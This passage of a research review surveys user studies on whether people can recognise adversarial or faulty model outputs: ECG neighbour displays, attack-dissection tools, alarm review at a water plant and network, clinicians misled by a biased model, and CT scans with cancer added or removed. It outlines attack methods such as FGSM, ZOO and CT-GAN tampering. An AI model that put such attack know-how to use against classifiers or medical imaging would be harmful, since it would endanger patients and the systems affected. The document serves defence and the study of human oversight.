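### Physicians and neighbouring heartbeats

Seeing neighbours led lay people to accept more wrong labels for dog breeds, perhaps because they didn't know the breeds well enough to spot the differences. Doctors should be better at spotting differences in a medical test. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), Suresh and colleagues tested an interactive neighbour display with 11 physicians and 3 fourth-year medical students. The data were electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, rather than photographs, and none had been altered to fool the model.

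A neural network assigned each heartbeat to one of four classes, one normal and three abnormal. The display showed the 50 training heartbeats whose representations in the network's final hidden layer were most similar to that of the heartbeat being classified. Each appeared as a dot, coloured by class and arranged in order of similarity. Users could drag across dots to overlay those heartbeats and see whether their shapes matched. In another version, they could also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the heartbeat being classified and see how the set of similar heartbeats changed.

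For comparison, participants used a display that showed the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that LIME rated most important. With each display, they judged 12 heartbeats, four of which the network had misclassified.

| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
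| Neighbours and editing | 67% | 50% |

With LIME, participants agreed with the network slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. With neighbours, they agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than with LIME, and no fewer correct ones. If every answer other than agreement counts as doubt, d′ was about −0.3 with LIME, 0.6 with neighbours and 0.4 with neighbours and editing. So the neighbours seem to have improved participants' judgement, rather than just making them more suspicious.

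However, the comparison has only 56 judgements per display, from fourteen people each assessing four misclassified heartbeats, and participants varied widely. The study had no display without an explanation, so the difference could mean that neighbours helped, that LIME hurt performance, or both.

Participants' comments while working suggest that the network's answer swayed some of them and that others found the explanations unclear. When using LIME, seven first leaned towards the right class but then talked themselves into the network's wrong one. One saw an abnormal heartbeat, noticed that the network had classified it as normal, and began to find features that looked normal. Others could not tell what a highlighted section was meant to show, such as whether its height or width mattered.

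Participants already knew how to read the neighbours, which were heartbeats. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant saw that the input lacked a small bump called a P-wave. The normal neighbours had one and the neighbours from an abnormal class did not, so the participant correctly overruled the network. The participant could make this comparison because the display included neighbours from any class, whereas the dog-breed display showed only neighbours from the predicted class.

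An attack could undermine this advantage. After an attack, the neighbours at a network's last layer tend to come from the wrong class, and the physicians' display used only the final hidden layer. All the participants gave the prediction less weight when the neighbouring heartbeats varied a lot, and felt more confident when they were consistent. A successful attack might produce 50 consistent neighbours from the wrong class. To notice the attack, a physician would have to see that the neighbours were consistent with each other but not with the input.

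Editing the heartbeat did not lead people to reject more wrong predictions, although this comparison is weak because the editing version always came last. Ten participants used editing to test specific ideas. One thought the network had called a heartbeat abnormal because it was narrow, stretched it, and saw the neighbours become more normal, as expected. Several others made small changes to see whether the prediction was stable. The medical students often did not know what to test, and felt that someone with more experience would. Suresh and colleagues suggested that the tool could propose small edits that switch the predicted class, and leave the user to decide which ones make sense.

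### Searching a whole collection

The tools described so far explain one input at a time, so they would not help with an attack that raised no alarm unless the reviewer had some reason to open that image. Another type of tool displays a whole collection of images and helps users find the ones worth opening.

Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, tested this with 20 employees of a large technology company, including designers, researchers and project managers. About a third had used machine learning for computer vision. The images came from 40 minutes of video of a hospital construction site, and none were adversarial. One model classified workers by how large they appeared in the frame, and another drew boxes around them. Both were more than 90% accurate.

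Ten participants searched for mistakes by writing database queries, with a researcher's help. The other ten could also use two interactive charts. A timeline showed how each model's answer and confidence changed over the video, so a sudden dip or switch stood out. A scatterplot compared two models on the same frames. If the classifier found no worker in a frame but the other model drew a box around one, at least one model was wrong.

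Each participant had 20 minutes per model. Song and colleagues sorted the mistakes they found into 11 patterns, such as motion blur or poor light.

| | Queries only | Queries and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Images found per pattern, classification | 6.4 | 20.3 |
| Images found per pattern, worker detection | 14.5 | 32.5 |
| Participants (of 10) who found each pattern, classification | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Participants (of 10) who found each pattern, worker detection | 4.3 | 6.4 |

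Over the whole classification task, the ten people with charts collected about 223 images, compared with 70 for those without, which is the largest benefit in any of the interactive studies. The people with charts also found some rare patterns that the other group missed, and reported less mental effort.

The number of images probably overstates the benefit. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, and the timeline made it easy to pick a whole run of them once a user had found one mistake. The number of people who found each pattern is a better measure, and it rose by roughly half. Song and colleagues did not report how many correct predictions participants picked by mistake, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. All participants were told to look for errors, and the tutorial had shown them examples.

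Both charts could in principle reveal an attack that an attack detector had missed. An attack that fooled only one of the two models would make them disagree, and an attack on a few frames could make the label switch suddenly. The researchers also suggested looking at images with confidence scores between 0.4 and 0.7, where a model seems to struggle, but this would miss attacked images that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

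### Tools for dissecting a known attack

Researchers have built several interactive tools specifically for adversarial examples. These tools help users understand how an attack works, and most work only if the attacked image has already been identified.

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents AEVis, an interactive tool developed with members of the team that won two international competitions for attacking image classifiers in 2017. AEVis compares an attacked image with the original and with clean images from the class that the network wrongly chose. For each image, it looks for the smallest set of neurons that would be enough to preserve the network's answer. These neurons and the connections between them form the image's datapath.

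An attacked panda should start on nearly the same path as the original panda and end on nearly the same path as a monkey, if "monkey" is the wrong label. AEVis measures this at each layer i with the difference between two distances:

diff(i) = ‖z_adv(i) − z_src(i)‖ − ‖z_adv(i) − z_tar(i)‖

Here z_adv(i), z_src(i) and z_tar(i) describe which neurons are on the paths of the attacked picture, the original panda and the monkey. Suppose the attacked picture's path at an early layer is 1 away from the panda's and 5 away from the monkey's, so the difference is 1 − 5 = −4. If the distances at the last layer are 6 and 2, the difference is 4. A rising difference means the attacked picture is moving away from its own class and towards the wrong one.

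The user sees these paths as streams that separate and join, and can open any layer to see which features its neurons respond to. Cao and colleagues asked one expert from the winning team to try this on 1,000 photographs and their attacked versions. The expert had helped set the requirements for AEVis and had tested its previous version on the same two image pairs that the new study describes.

In one pair, the attack had changed a panda's label to "guenon", a kind of monkey. The expert found neurons that detected the black outline of an ear in the original but not in the attacked version, and traced this to an earlier group of neurons that had not responded to the boundary between black and white. Other neurons had detected an eye in the upper right corner of the attacked picture, where the original had none. Together with a dark strip that looked like a nose, this had activated neurons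 that respond to monkey faces. In the other pair, the attack had changed a cannon's label to "racket". The network no longer detected the cannon's wheel, and it responded more strongly to streaks on the ground that resembled a net.

This explains an attack much more fully than a saliency map does, showing both why the right label disappeared and why the wrong one replaced it. But the expert never had to recognise an attack, because the list contained attacked images with scores for how obviously adversarial each one was, and the expert deliberately chose two with medium scores. The analysis also needed the clean original, which a reviewer will rarely have.

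A reviewer also could not use the separating and joining paths as a reliable sign of attack. Cao and colleagues ran an automatic test of how often the pattern appeared, using a strict rule that the difference had to rise continuously through the last eight layers. They attacked ten images from each of 100 classes and compared each misclassified image with clean images from the class it was mistaken for. With the most similar clean image, the pattern appeared in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 1% for an older method of finding the paths. The researchers designed the test to compare the two methods, not to detect attacks, and a looser rule would find the pattern more often. But they did not run it on ordinary errors, so it doesn't show whether the pattern distinguishes attacks from those errors.

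Other tools have the same requirement. *DetectorDetective* (2022), for example, examines object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them. The user picks a clean image, and the tool shows it beside its attacked version, with saliency maps and the response of each main part of the detector for both. The maps highlight the regions that helped the attack succeed. Individual regions can also be tested by copying small squares from the attacked picture into the clean one and recording how much each square lowers the probability of the right class. This test measures the effect of the attacker's own changes, so it gives a more direct answer than a saliency map, but it requires both pictures.

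Side-by-side maps could still help train reviewers. Someone who had studied many pairs might learn how a classifier's maps usually change under attack, and then recognise the change without seeing the original. The five radiologists trained in a similar way, on pairs of real and altered mammograms, and only one clearly improved. None of the tools in this group has been tested this way.

### What learners and teachers did with AdvEx

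The evaluation of AdvEx, a teaching tool, in *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) was a successful test of learning, but it did not measure whether users could recognise adversarial examples. The tool shows small photographs as circles on a chart, with pictures that the classifier represents as similar placed close together. The left half of each circle has the colour of the true class, and the right half has the colour of the predicted class. When the user strengthens the attack with a slider, circles drift across the chart and their right halves change colour. Clicking on a circle shows the original picture, the attacker's noise, the altered picture and the classifier's confidence before and after.

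The learners studied the fast gradient sign method, a simpler relative of PGD that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

J is the classifier's error for the true label. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient ∇J is positive, negative or zero, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. The slider set ε to 0, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

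Twelve people who knew some machine learning but little about attacks took a quiz, used the tool for an average of 16 minutes, and took a longer quiz. The researchers excluded two who had answered fewer than half of the basic questions correctly. The other ten scored 50% on questions about attacks beforehand and 93% afterwards. Their scores on basic machine learning, which the tool did not teach, stayed about the same, at 85% before and 82.5% after. With all twelve included, the score on attacks rose from 52% to 90%.

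Such a large rise probably reflects real learning, although participants had already seen some of the later questions. There was no comparison group, so a short text might have taught them as much. All 12 participants said they had learned about attacks and would recommend the tool.

The quiz results don't show whether these people would notice an attacked picture. AdvEx always showed them which picture was altered, and the two colours of each circle showed whether the classifier was wrong. On a new image at work, the left half of the circle would have no colour, because the reviewer would still be trying to establish the true class. The circle would also have no earlier position to compare with its current one. A person could understand why the attack works and still miss it, as the participants with a machine-learning background in *IAP* usually did.

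Seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject, also spent up to an hour with AdvEx. They compared four classifiers under two attacks. The additional attack, ZOO, has no access to the classifier's internals. It looks for an altered picture x′ that keeps this sum small:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the total size of the change, and f is large while the attack is failing. The constant c sets how much success matters compared with keeping the change small. ZOO cannot calculate the gradient, so it estimates it from how the classifier's confidence scores respond to slight changes in the input.

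The experts liked the tool and drew sensible conclusions from it. One pointed out that the confidence chart could show how ZOO pushes pictures only just past the boundary between two classes, and also observed that deeper networks do not necessarily withstand attacks better. These conclusions concern attacks and classifiers in general, and the experts drew them while looking at pictures they knew had been attacked.

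The display showed the true labels, but one expert still found it hard at times to tell the points that the classifier had got wrong because of the attack from those it would have got wrong anyway. The expert suggested displaying the original prediction next to the current one, which again depends on having the clean picture.

### Learning from a detector's mistakes

A tool can also help people study how a detector fails, including its false alarms. *ASAP* (Huang, Ueno and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a program that detects AI-generated pictures. These pictures are not adversarial examples, because nobody altered them to fool a particular classifier, but this detector also misses some of them and flags some real pictures as AI-generated.

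ASAP groups similar pictures into cells and marks the cells where the detector often fails. Opening a cell shows its pictures, each with a coloured circle for the correct answer and a coloured shadow for the detector's answer. The user can then see 16 heat maps for a picture, one for each of 16 numbers that the detector calculates. A bar below each map shows how strongly that number pushed the answer towards "real" or "fake". An ordinary saliency map can show that a detector relied on a face, but not whether the face pushed the answer towards "real" or "fake".

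Huang and colleagues illustrate what a user might find with worked examples about an imaginary analyst:

| Pictures | Detector's error | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces | Missed | Sunglasses, glasses or microphones on or near the face |
| Real faces | False alarm | Certain hair, or a blurred background |
| "Real" horses | False alarm | Scenes from 3D video games |

Patterns like these could help someone review alarms. For example, a reviewer who knew that blurred backgrounds often cause false alarms could treat an alarm on such a portrait with more caution. The horses show that the labels need checking too, since a horse in a video game is "real" only because it is labelled that way in the detector's training collection.

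Ten people tested the tool: eight graduate students in computer science, one postdoctoral researcher and one graduate student in education technology. All were competent at editing and examining images, but none reviewed alarms in the study. They first had to find five recurring patterns in generated horses and faces, which took eight minutes on average. They then spent an average of 18 minutes working out how the detector handled pictures of people riding horses. All completed both tasks, and most rated the tool highly.

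Participants tended to start with the cells where the detector had missed the most generated pictures, which they could find only because ASAP had marked them. One participant commented that the detector accepted a picture when the rider looked realistic and rejected it when the rider looked fake. This is plausible, but the participant already knew which riders were fake. Researchers could have tested the explanation by hiding the labels on a new set of pictures and asking participants which of the detector's answers were wrong.

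Huang and colleagues also note that a heat map can show that the mouth was important without showing whether its shape, its texture or a faulty edge made the difference. A user who guesses wrong could learn a rule that fails on other pictures.

Eighteen minutes is too long to spend on a single alarm, but it may be reasonable if it reveals a pattern that applies to hundreds of them. This kind of tool could save a reviewer time in that way. But finding such a pattern requires a collection of past images whose true status is already known. Huang and colleagues designed ASAP for such collections and leave its use on images of unknown status to future work.

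## Can reviewers tell false alarms from real ones, and find what was missed?

To clear false alarms, a reviewer decides which flagged images to dismiss. To find missed attacks, the reviewer must first choose which of the images the system passed to open. In the 10,000-image example, 90 of the 585 images the system flagged are attacked, compared with only 10 of the 9,415 it passed.

There is no direct test on adversarial images, so the closest evidence comes from studies of security alarms in other kinds of data and of doctors reading X-rays with a program that is sometimes wrong.

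### What a reviewer does to the totals

Suppose a reviewer goes through the 585 alarms, keeps 80% of the real ones and clears 70% of the false ones.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images still flagged | 90 | 72 |
| Clean images still flagged | 495 | about 149 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 33% |
| Attacks missed in total | 10 | 28 |

The remaining alarms are twice as likely to be real, but the reviewer has dismissed 18 attacks, so the number of missed attacks has almost tripled. Reviewing alarms can never lower that number. This reviewer clears about 19 false alarms for every attack dismissed, which is worthwhile only if following up 19 false alarms is worse than missing one attack.

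The operator could also get rid of false alarms by raising the detector's threshold. The detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images, so its d′ is 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.93 before rounding. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, d′ stays the same when the threshold moves. After the review, 1.5% of all clean images are still flagged. If the detector reached that rate by itself, its hit rate would satisfy:

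z(hit rate) = 2.93 − 2.17 = 0.76

This corresponds to a hit rate of about 78%. The stricter detector would catch 78 attacks, while the reviewer kept only 72. To do better than the stricter detector, the reviewer would have to keep more than 86% of the real alarms while still clearing 70% of the false ones. Real detectors may not follow the theory exactly, but the comparison shows that a reviewer can improve an alarm list and still not be worth using, because a stricter detector would do better.

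### Alarms at a water-treatment plant

Lohfink, Duque Anton and colleagues (2019), in *Security in Process*, asked people to do both tasks with sensor readings from a water-treatment process that had been deliberately attacked. Their detector compares each stretch of one sensor's readings with every other stretch of the same length and records the distance to the closest match. A stretch that resembles no other gets a high score.

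The display draws each sensor's readings as a spiral, with time running from the centre outwards. Colour shows the reading, and a thicker line means a higher anomaly score. If each turn covers one cycle of the process, the colours line up from turn to turn, and anything that disrupts the cycle breaks the pattern. Users can adjust how much time each turn covers until the pattern appears.

Fifteen people tried the display after a short introduction. Eleven had a background in IT or electrical engineering, and none had experience in security. The researchers had added one false alarm to the data and deleted one real alarm to create a missed attack.

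| Task | Participants who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Confirm a real alarm | 93% |
| Recognise a false alarm | 85% |
| Recognise that an uncertain alarm was an attack | 100% |
| Recognise that an uncertain alarm was harmless | 93% |
| Notice the attack that had no alarm | 100% |
| Name the sensor that this attack affected | 93% |

Each figure comes from a single question. The 85% fits 11 correct answers out of 13, so two people apparently gave no answer. Its 95% interval is about 58% to 96%. Nobody did the same tasks with an ordinary line chart, so the study can't show how much the spirals helped.

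The perfect score for the missed attack needs the most caution. The researchers told participants to navigate to a stretch that the system had marked as normal and asked what looked suspicious there. Participants therefore didn't have to decide where to look, which is the hardest part of the task, and they could infer from the question that there was something to find. It was also the last task, and Lohfink and colleagues took the perfect result as a sign that participants had learned from the earlier ones. The researchers asked no matching question about an unflagged stretch without an attack, so it is unknown how often participants would have suspected harmless data.

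Both planted errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. The missed attack was one that the detector had caught, so it probably stood out more than an attack that a detector really misses. The researchers added the false alarm themselves, whereas a detector's own false alarms fall on data that it rated as unusual. Such false alarms may still be easy to dismiss. In an example that the researchers worked through, the detector had raised one false alarm of its own, and the readings around it showed no visible change.

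Another alarm in that example came from the point where the researchers had joined two recordings. The cycle did break there, but no attacker had caused it, so a reviewer who confirmed the alarm would be mistaking a real break in the data for an attack.

### Why sensor readings may be easier than images

Unlike a photograph, a repeating process gives reviewers a reference, because each cycle shows what the next one should look like. This reference is close to the clean original that students in *Hide and Seek* found so useful.

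An attack on a plant also tends to have physical effects that spread. In one case, attackers held a valve open and froze the tank's level reading, so the tank overflowed and a later stage fell behind schedule. The delay appeared as an unusually long stretch of low values at a pressure sensor two stages away. In another case, the disturbance was visible at a sensor for which the detector had raised no alarm. An attacker who changes pixels doesn't have to cause such side effects, because only the classifier's output has to change.

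Even so, two of the attacks on the plant left little trace in the readings, so a display of the data can't help reviewers detect them, however well they understand the display.

### Network intrusion alerts

Participants in a study of computer networks found false alarms much harder. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that learns which information is most useful for judging an alert, such as packet counts or the content of the traffic. Charts show how strongly each selected item counts for or against each type of event, next to typical values from past traffic. The assistant does not recommend an answer.

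Thirteen people took part, and 12 of them had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts in each of three conditions: with all the information and no assistant, with only the information the assistant selected, and with a selection they could change. In each set of four, an automatic classifier had originally identified one attack and one harmless event correctly, raised one false alarm and missed one attack.

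| Type of case | All information | Assistant's selection | Selection they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack, correctly flagged | 84.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless event, correctly passed | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| False alarm | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Missed attack | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| All cases | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |

Without the assistant, nobody recognised the false alarm. With its selection, 7 of 13 did, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the overall improvement. The benefit disappeared when participants could bring back the rest of the information. They said the full and selected versions sometimes pointed to different answers, and they did not know which to believe. The condition that let them bring back information always came last and used its own alerts, so tiredness or harder cases may also have contributed.

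The rise from 0 to 7 is less reliable than it looks, because each participant judged only one false alarm per condition. The assistant's own classifier got one of the study's three false alarms right, so participants' success may have depended on which false alarm they were given.

As in the water-treatment study, participants scored high on missed attacks because the researchers handed them every case, so nobody had to find the missed attacks among ordinary traffic.

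The two studies differ sharply on false alarms, perhaps partly because of how the false alarms arose. The water-treatment study used false alarms placed in the data by hand. Singh and colleagues chose cases that had actually confused a classifier, so the evidence participants saw was also confusing. A false alarm on an image could be of either kind. If a detector responds to a faint texture that people can't see, the picture will look normal, so a reviewer may easily dismiss the false alarm but would dismiss a real attack just as easily.

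Applying the rates from both studies to the 585 alarms shows how much the outcome depends on whether reviewers can tell false alarms from real ones. The last two rows count every wrong answer about a real attack as a dismissal, although some participants may have recognised an attack and named the wrong type.

| Reviewer performs like | Attacks kept | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real | Attacks missed in total |
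|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Participants with spirals | 84 | 74 | 53% | 16 |
| Participants with all network information | 76 | 495 | 13% | 24 |
| Participants with the assistant's selection | 90 | 229 | 28% | 10 |

A reviewer who cannot recognise false alarms makes the list worse, because the only alarms they remove are real ones. None of these rates was measured on images, so the table shows a range of possibilities rather than a forecast.

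### Doctors and a biased model

The clearest evidence about heat maps and false alarms comes from a randomised experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray that no attacker had altered.

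The clinicians first judged two cases alone. They then judged six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of them also saw heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat map for one of these patients highlighted bone outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

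| | Change in accuracy, no heat map | Change in accuracy, heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy when working alone. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment can't exclude a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would recover less than two-thirds of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model.

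Most of the loss came from lower specificity, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. Specificity is the share of patients without a disease whom the clinicians correctly judge not to have it, so the drop means they accepted the model's false alarms. Heat maps did little to prevent this, even though the researchers had designed them to look obviously wrong. Jabbour said the team had expected participants to notice the misplaced highlights and stop relying on the model.

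The clinicians were well placed to review alarms, with relevant training, other evidence about the patient, and a map that plainly highlighted the wrong place. The map of an attacked image may be much less revealing. However, the experiment was an online survey with no patients at risk, and its participants were younger than clinicians in general. People who specialise in reviewing a model's errors might also learn to read the maps better.

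### Highlighted regions or a comparison image

Another randomised experiment, from 2022, tested which kind of explanation helps doctors more. It involved 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. They read eight chest X-rays with advice that they were told came from a program that performed about as well as experts. The advice was a mock-up, correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Again, none of the images was an adversarial example.

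One group of physicians saw boxes drawn around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis, which work much like a simple saliency map. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, similar to a nearest-neighbour display with one neighbour from the predicted class.

| Program's advice | Physicians correct with boxes | Physicians correct with a comparison image |
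|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped more when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong with either display, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Physicians spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes, about 19 seconds compared with 23. A measure of how readily people followed the program without checking, which combined speed and agreement, was higher with boxes whether the program was right or wrong. Physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so asking them which display they preferred would not have revealed the effect.

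At these rates, boxes give better results overall unless the program is wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. Most programs are wrong less often than that, so boxes are the better choice for them. But on the alarm list in the 10,000-image example, 85% of the alarms are false. A display that makes reviewers more likely to agree with the program could do harm there, even if it helps elsewhere. Reviewers who knew how many alarms were false might become more sceptical.

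Two of the eight X-rays happened to test a false alarm and a missed case.

| Patient's X-ray | Program's wrong advice | Correct with boxes | Correct with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pneumonia | 6 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) | Normal | 5 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

When the program gave the right advice on these same images, 92% of physicians were correct about the normal X-ray and 88% about the hernia. With the wrong advice, only 30% recognised the false alarm and 21% found the hernia. One image of each kind can't show which task is harder in general. The physicians gave a diagnosis only after seeing the advice, so we don't know how many would have found the hernia without it.

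The hernia is still a useful contrast with the missed attack at the water-treatment plant. In both studies, people had the right item open in front of them. The participants, who all found the attack, had been asked what was suspicious, while the physicians had just read that the image was normal. Opening an image that a system has passed is therefore not enough to ensure that a reviewer finds what was missed, because the all-clear may influence what the reviewer sees.

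### Do people judge a map by whether it looks right?

One possible reason explanations fail is that people check whether a map looks sensible, not whether it describes the model correctly. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties, calling a map faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves and aligned if it highlights what a knowledgeable person would expect, such as the affected part of a lung.

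To express faithfulness as one number, the researchers used a score between 0 and 1. For a method that fits a simple model around one image, as LIME does, the score is the share of slightly changed versions of the image for which the simple model gives the same or nearly the same output as the real one:

F = (versions on which the two models agree) / (all versions tested)

A map with a score of 0.05 says almost nothing reliable about the model.

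Twenty-two computer science students and 22 doctors learned what the score meant. They then saw images with maps that the researchers had drawn by hand in either an expected or an irrelevant place, each with a very high or very low score. The models were all imaginary, but the researchers told participants that each was 97% accurate. Participants rated each model on a five-point scale from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (+2).

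One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The table shows how much the average rating rose when one property of the explanation improved. It includes only doctors who had classified all four X-rays correctly and students who had classified all four wrongly.

| Improvement in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Expected place instead of irrelevant, high score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
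| Expected place instead of irrelevant, low score | +1.11 | 0 |
| High score instead of low, expected place | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High score instead of low, irrelevant place | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the first two results for doctors passed the researchers' strict test of significance. The second is the most informative, because doctors trusted the model much more when the map highlighted the right part of the lung, even though they knew the map had a very low score. They did not ignore the score completely, since a high score seemed to add some trust when the map also looked right.

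Han and colleagues concluded that experts rely on appearance and lay people on faithfulness, but the evidence is stronger for experts. The students were the lay people on the X-rays, and their ratings hardly changed with either property. The evidence for lay people comes from a task with male and female butterflies, where the doctors were the lay people because the researchers had explained the task only to the students. A high faithfulness score raised the doctors' ratings by 0.45 to 0.80 points.

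After a short lesson in which the researchers taught both groups to tell two butterfly species apart, both began to judge maps by which part of the image they highlighted, so this habit does not require years of training. The habit is sensible if the map is faithful, because a model that relies on the wrong part of the image should probably be rejected. It fails when a map looks right for reasons unrelated to the model's answer. A reviewer who judged maps this way would accept an attacked picture of a bird as long as the map highlighted the bird, and might suspect a clean picture whose map highlighted the sky.

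This makes the result with the biased model more surprising, since maps that highlighted bone outside the lungs should have failed such a check. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Han and colleagues asked people to judge the model, with the map as their main evidence. Jabbour and colleagues asked for a diagnosis, and a clinician thinking about the patient might never consider what the map implied about the model. If so, an interface that asked reviewers whether the map makes sense before asking about the image might help them use the same map better, though neither study tested this.

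### Searching the images that raised no alarm

For missed attacks, the number a reviewer finds depends on how many images they open as well as on what they recognise:

attacks found = attacks missed × share of unflagged images opened × hit rate

If the reviewer in the 10,000-image example had time to open another 585 images, picked at random from the 9,415 without an alarm, they would see 6.2% of those images. Even with a perfect hit rate, as in the water-treatment study, they would find on average 0.6 of the 10 missed attacks. With the 62% hit rate of the students who had three clean images for comparison, the average would fall to 0.4, and the reviewer would also wrongly flag about 73 clean images. Finding half of the missed attacks at that hit rate would mean opening about 7,600 images.

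A better explanation of each image would hardly change these figures, because it can raise only the hit rate. Reviewers first need a way to choose which images to open, such as charts of the whole collection or a score for how unusual each input is.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an input resembles a program's training data. In the study, 192 lay participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw simulated results from three health programs, one of which classified photographs of skin. Some of the results came with the score. The inputs included unsuitable ones but no adversarial examples, and there were no heat maps. Participants trusted results with high scores more and those with low scores less. Their willingness to act on a result shifted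 in the same direction, but by less.

That response is useful only when the score is right. Park and colleagues scaled it so that 95% of ordinary inputs would get at least 90, so any unsuitable input the detector misses also gets at least 90. The detector would often miss inputs that are only slightly unusual. On skin photographs from a different collection, the program's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but the two detectors behind the score recognised only 10% and 26% of those photographs as different. A reviewer who opened the lowest-scoring images first would reach most of those photographs last. The experiment did not include misleading scores, so it can't show whether anyone would have questioned a high score on an input that looked wrong.

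## How often do people notice when nobody has warned them?

Someone who opens an image for another reason may notice an attack that raised no alarm. Few studies have measured how often this happens, because most experiments give participants a hint.

### Three kinds of hint

Telling participants that some images are fake is the plainest hint, but a direct question has much the same effect. In the mammogram study, Zhou and colleagues told the radiologists only that they would be assessing mammograms, but asked whether each one was real, which revealed what the study was about. The four radiologists in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* also had to say whether each X-ray was real or AI-generated, although they did not know how many were fake.

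A high share of attacked images can also alert participants to the attacks. If half of the images in a test are attacked, a participant who has seen 20 images has seen about ten attacked ones, and may start looking for others after noticing one. If only 1% of images were attacked, there would be an 82% chance that none of those 20 were.

Three studies included people who had not been warned what to look for. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) asked radiologists to diagnose CT scans without telling them that the researchers had altered most of the scans. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026), describes a similar test with AI-generated X-rays. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) asked people to assess faulty classifiers,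 but did not tell some participants what kind of fault to expect.

The table sorts these and some of the earlier experiments by how much participants knew, starting with the strongest hint.

| What participants knew | Experiment | Share of altered or faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| Saw examples of altered images, then judged every image | Redgrave and Czajka, birds | 80% altered |
| Knew about the tampering and looked for it | Mirsky and colleagues, second trial | 50% altered |
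| Had to say whether each image was real | Zhou and colleagues, mammograms | 50% altered in the mixed sets |
| Had to say whether each label was right | Nguyen and colleagues, heat maps and neighbours | 67% wrongly labelled, half of those by an attack |
| Answered an open question about anything unusual | RSNA, first phase | 50% AI-generated |
| Rated a classifier without knowing the possible fault | Adebayo and colleagues, unwarned group | Some classifiers faulty |
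| Made diagnoses, then answered questions afterwards | Mirsky and colleagues, first trial | 75% altered |

The missed-attack task in the water-treatment study belongs near the top, because participants knew where to look.

### CT scans with cancer added or removed

Mirsky and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker inside a hospital's network could change a patient's diagnosis. Their program cuts a small cube out of a three-dimensional lung scan and blanks its centre. A generative network fills the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. A network trained on large nodules adds signs of cancer, and another trained on tiny benign nodules removes them. The program then adds noise that matches the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

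As in the mammogram study, the altered scans had to deceive readers as well as software.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of these and removed it from another 30. They then revealed the attack and asked the radiologists to find fake and removed nodules in 20 new scans. Five of these had cancer added, five had it removed and ten were untouched. The paper gives two sets of error rates.

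| Wrong diagnoses | Added cancer, before → after warning | Removed cancer, before → after warning |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's introduction | 99% → 60% | 94% → 87% |
| Paper's results section | 99.2% → 70% | 95.8% → 90% |

The difference probably comes from a cancer-screening program that the researchers tested on the same scans. After the warning, three radiologists each judged five scans with added cancer, and 9 wrong diagnoses out of 15 would give 60%. Counting the program as a fourth reader that was wrong every time would give 14 out of 20, or 70%. The same addition reproduces the other three figures, so the introduction's rates better reflect what people did. The paper's detailed table differs again for removals in the first trial, with the radiologists missing the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) and the program missing it in 26 of 30.

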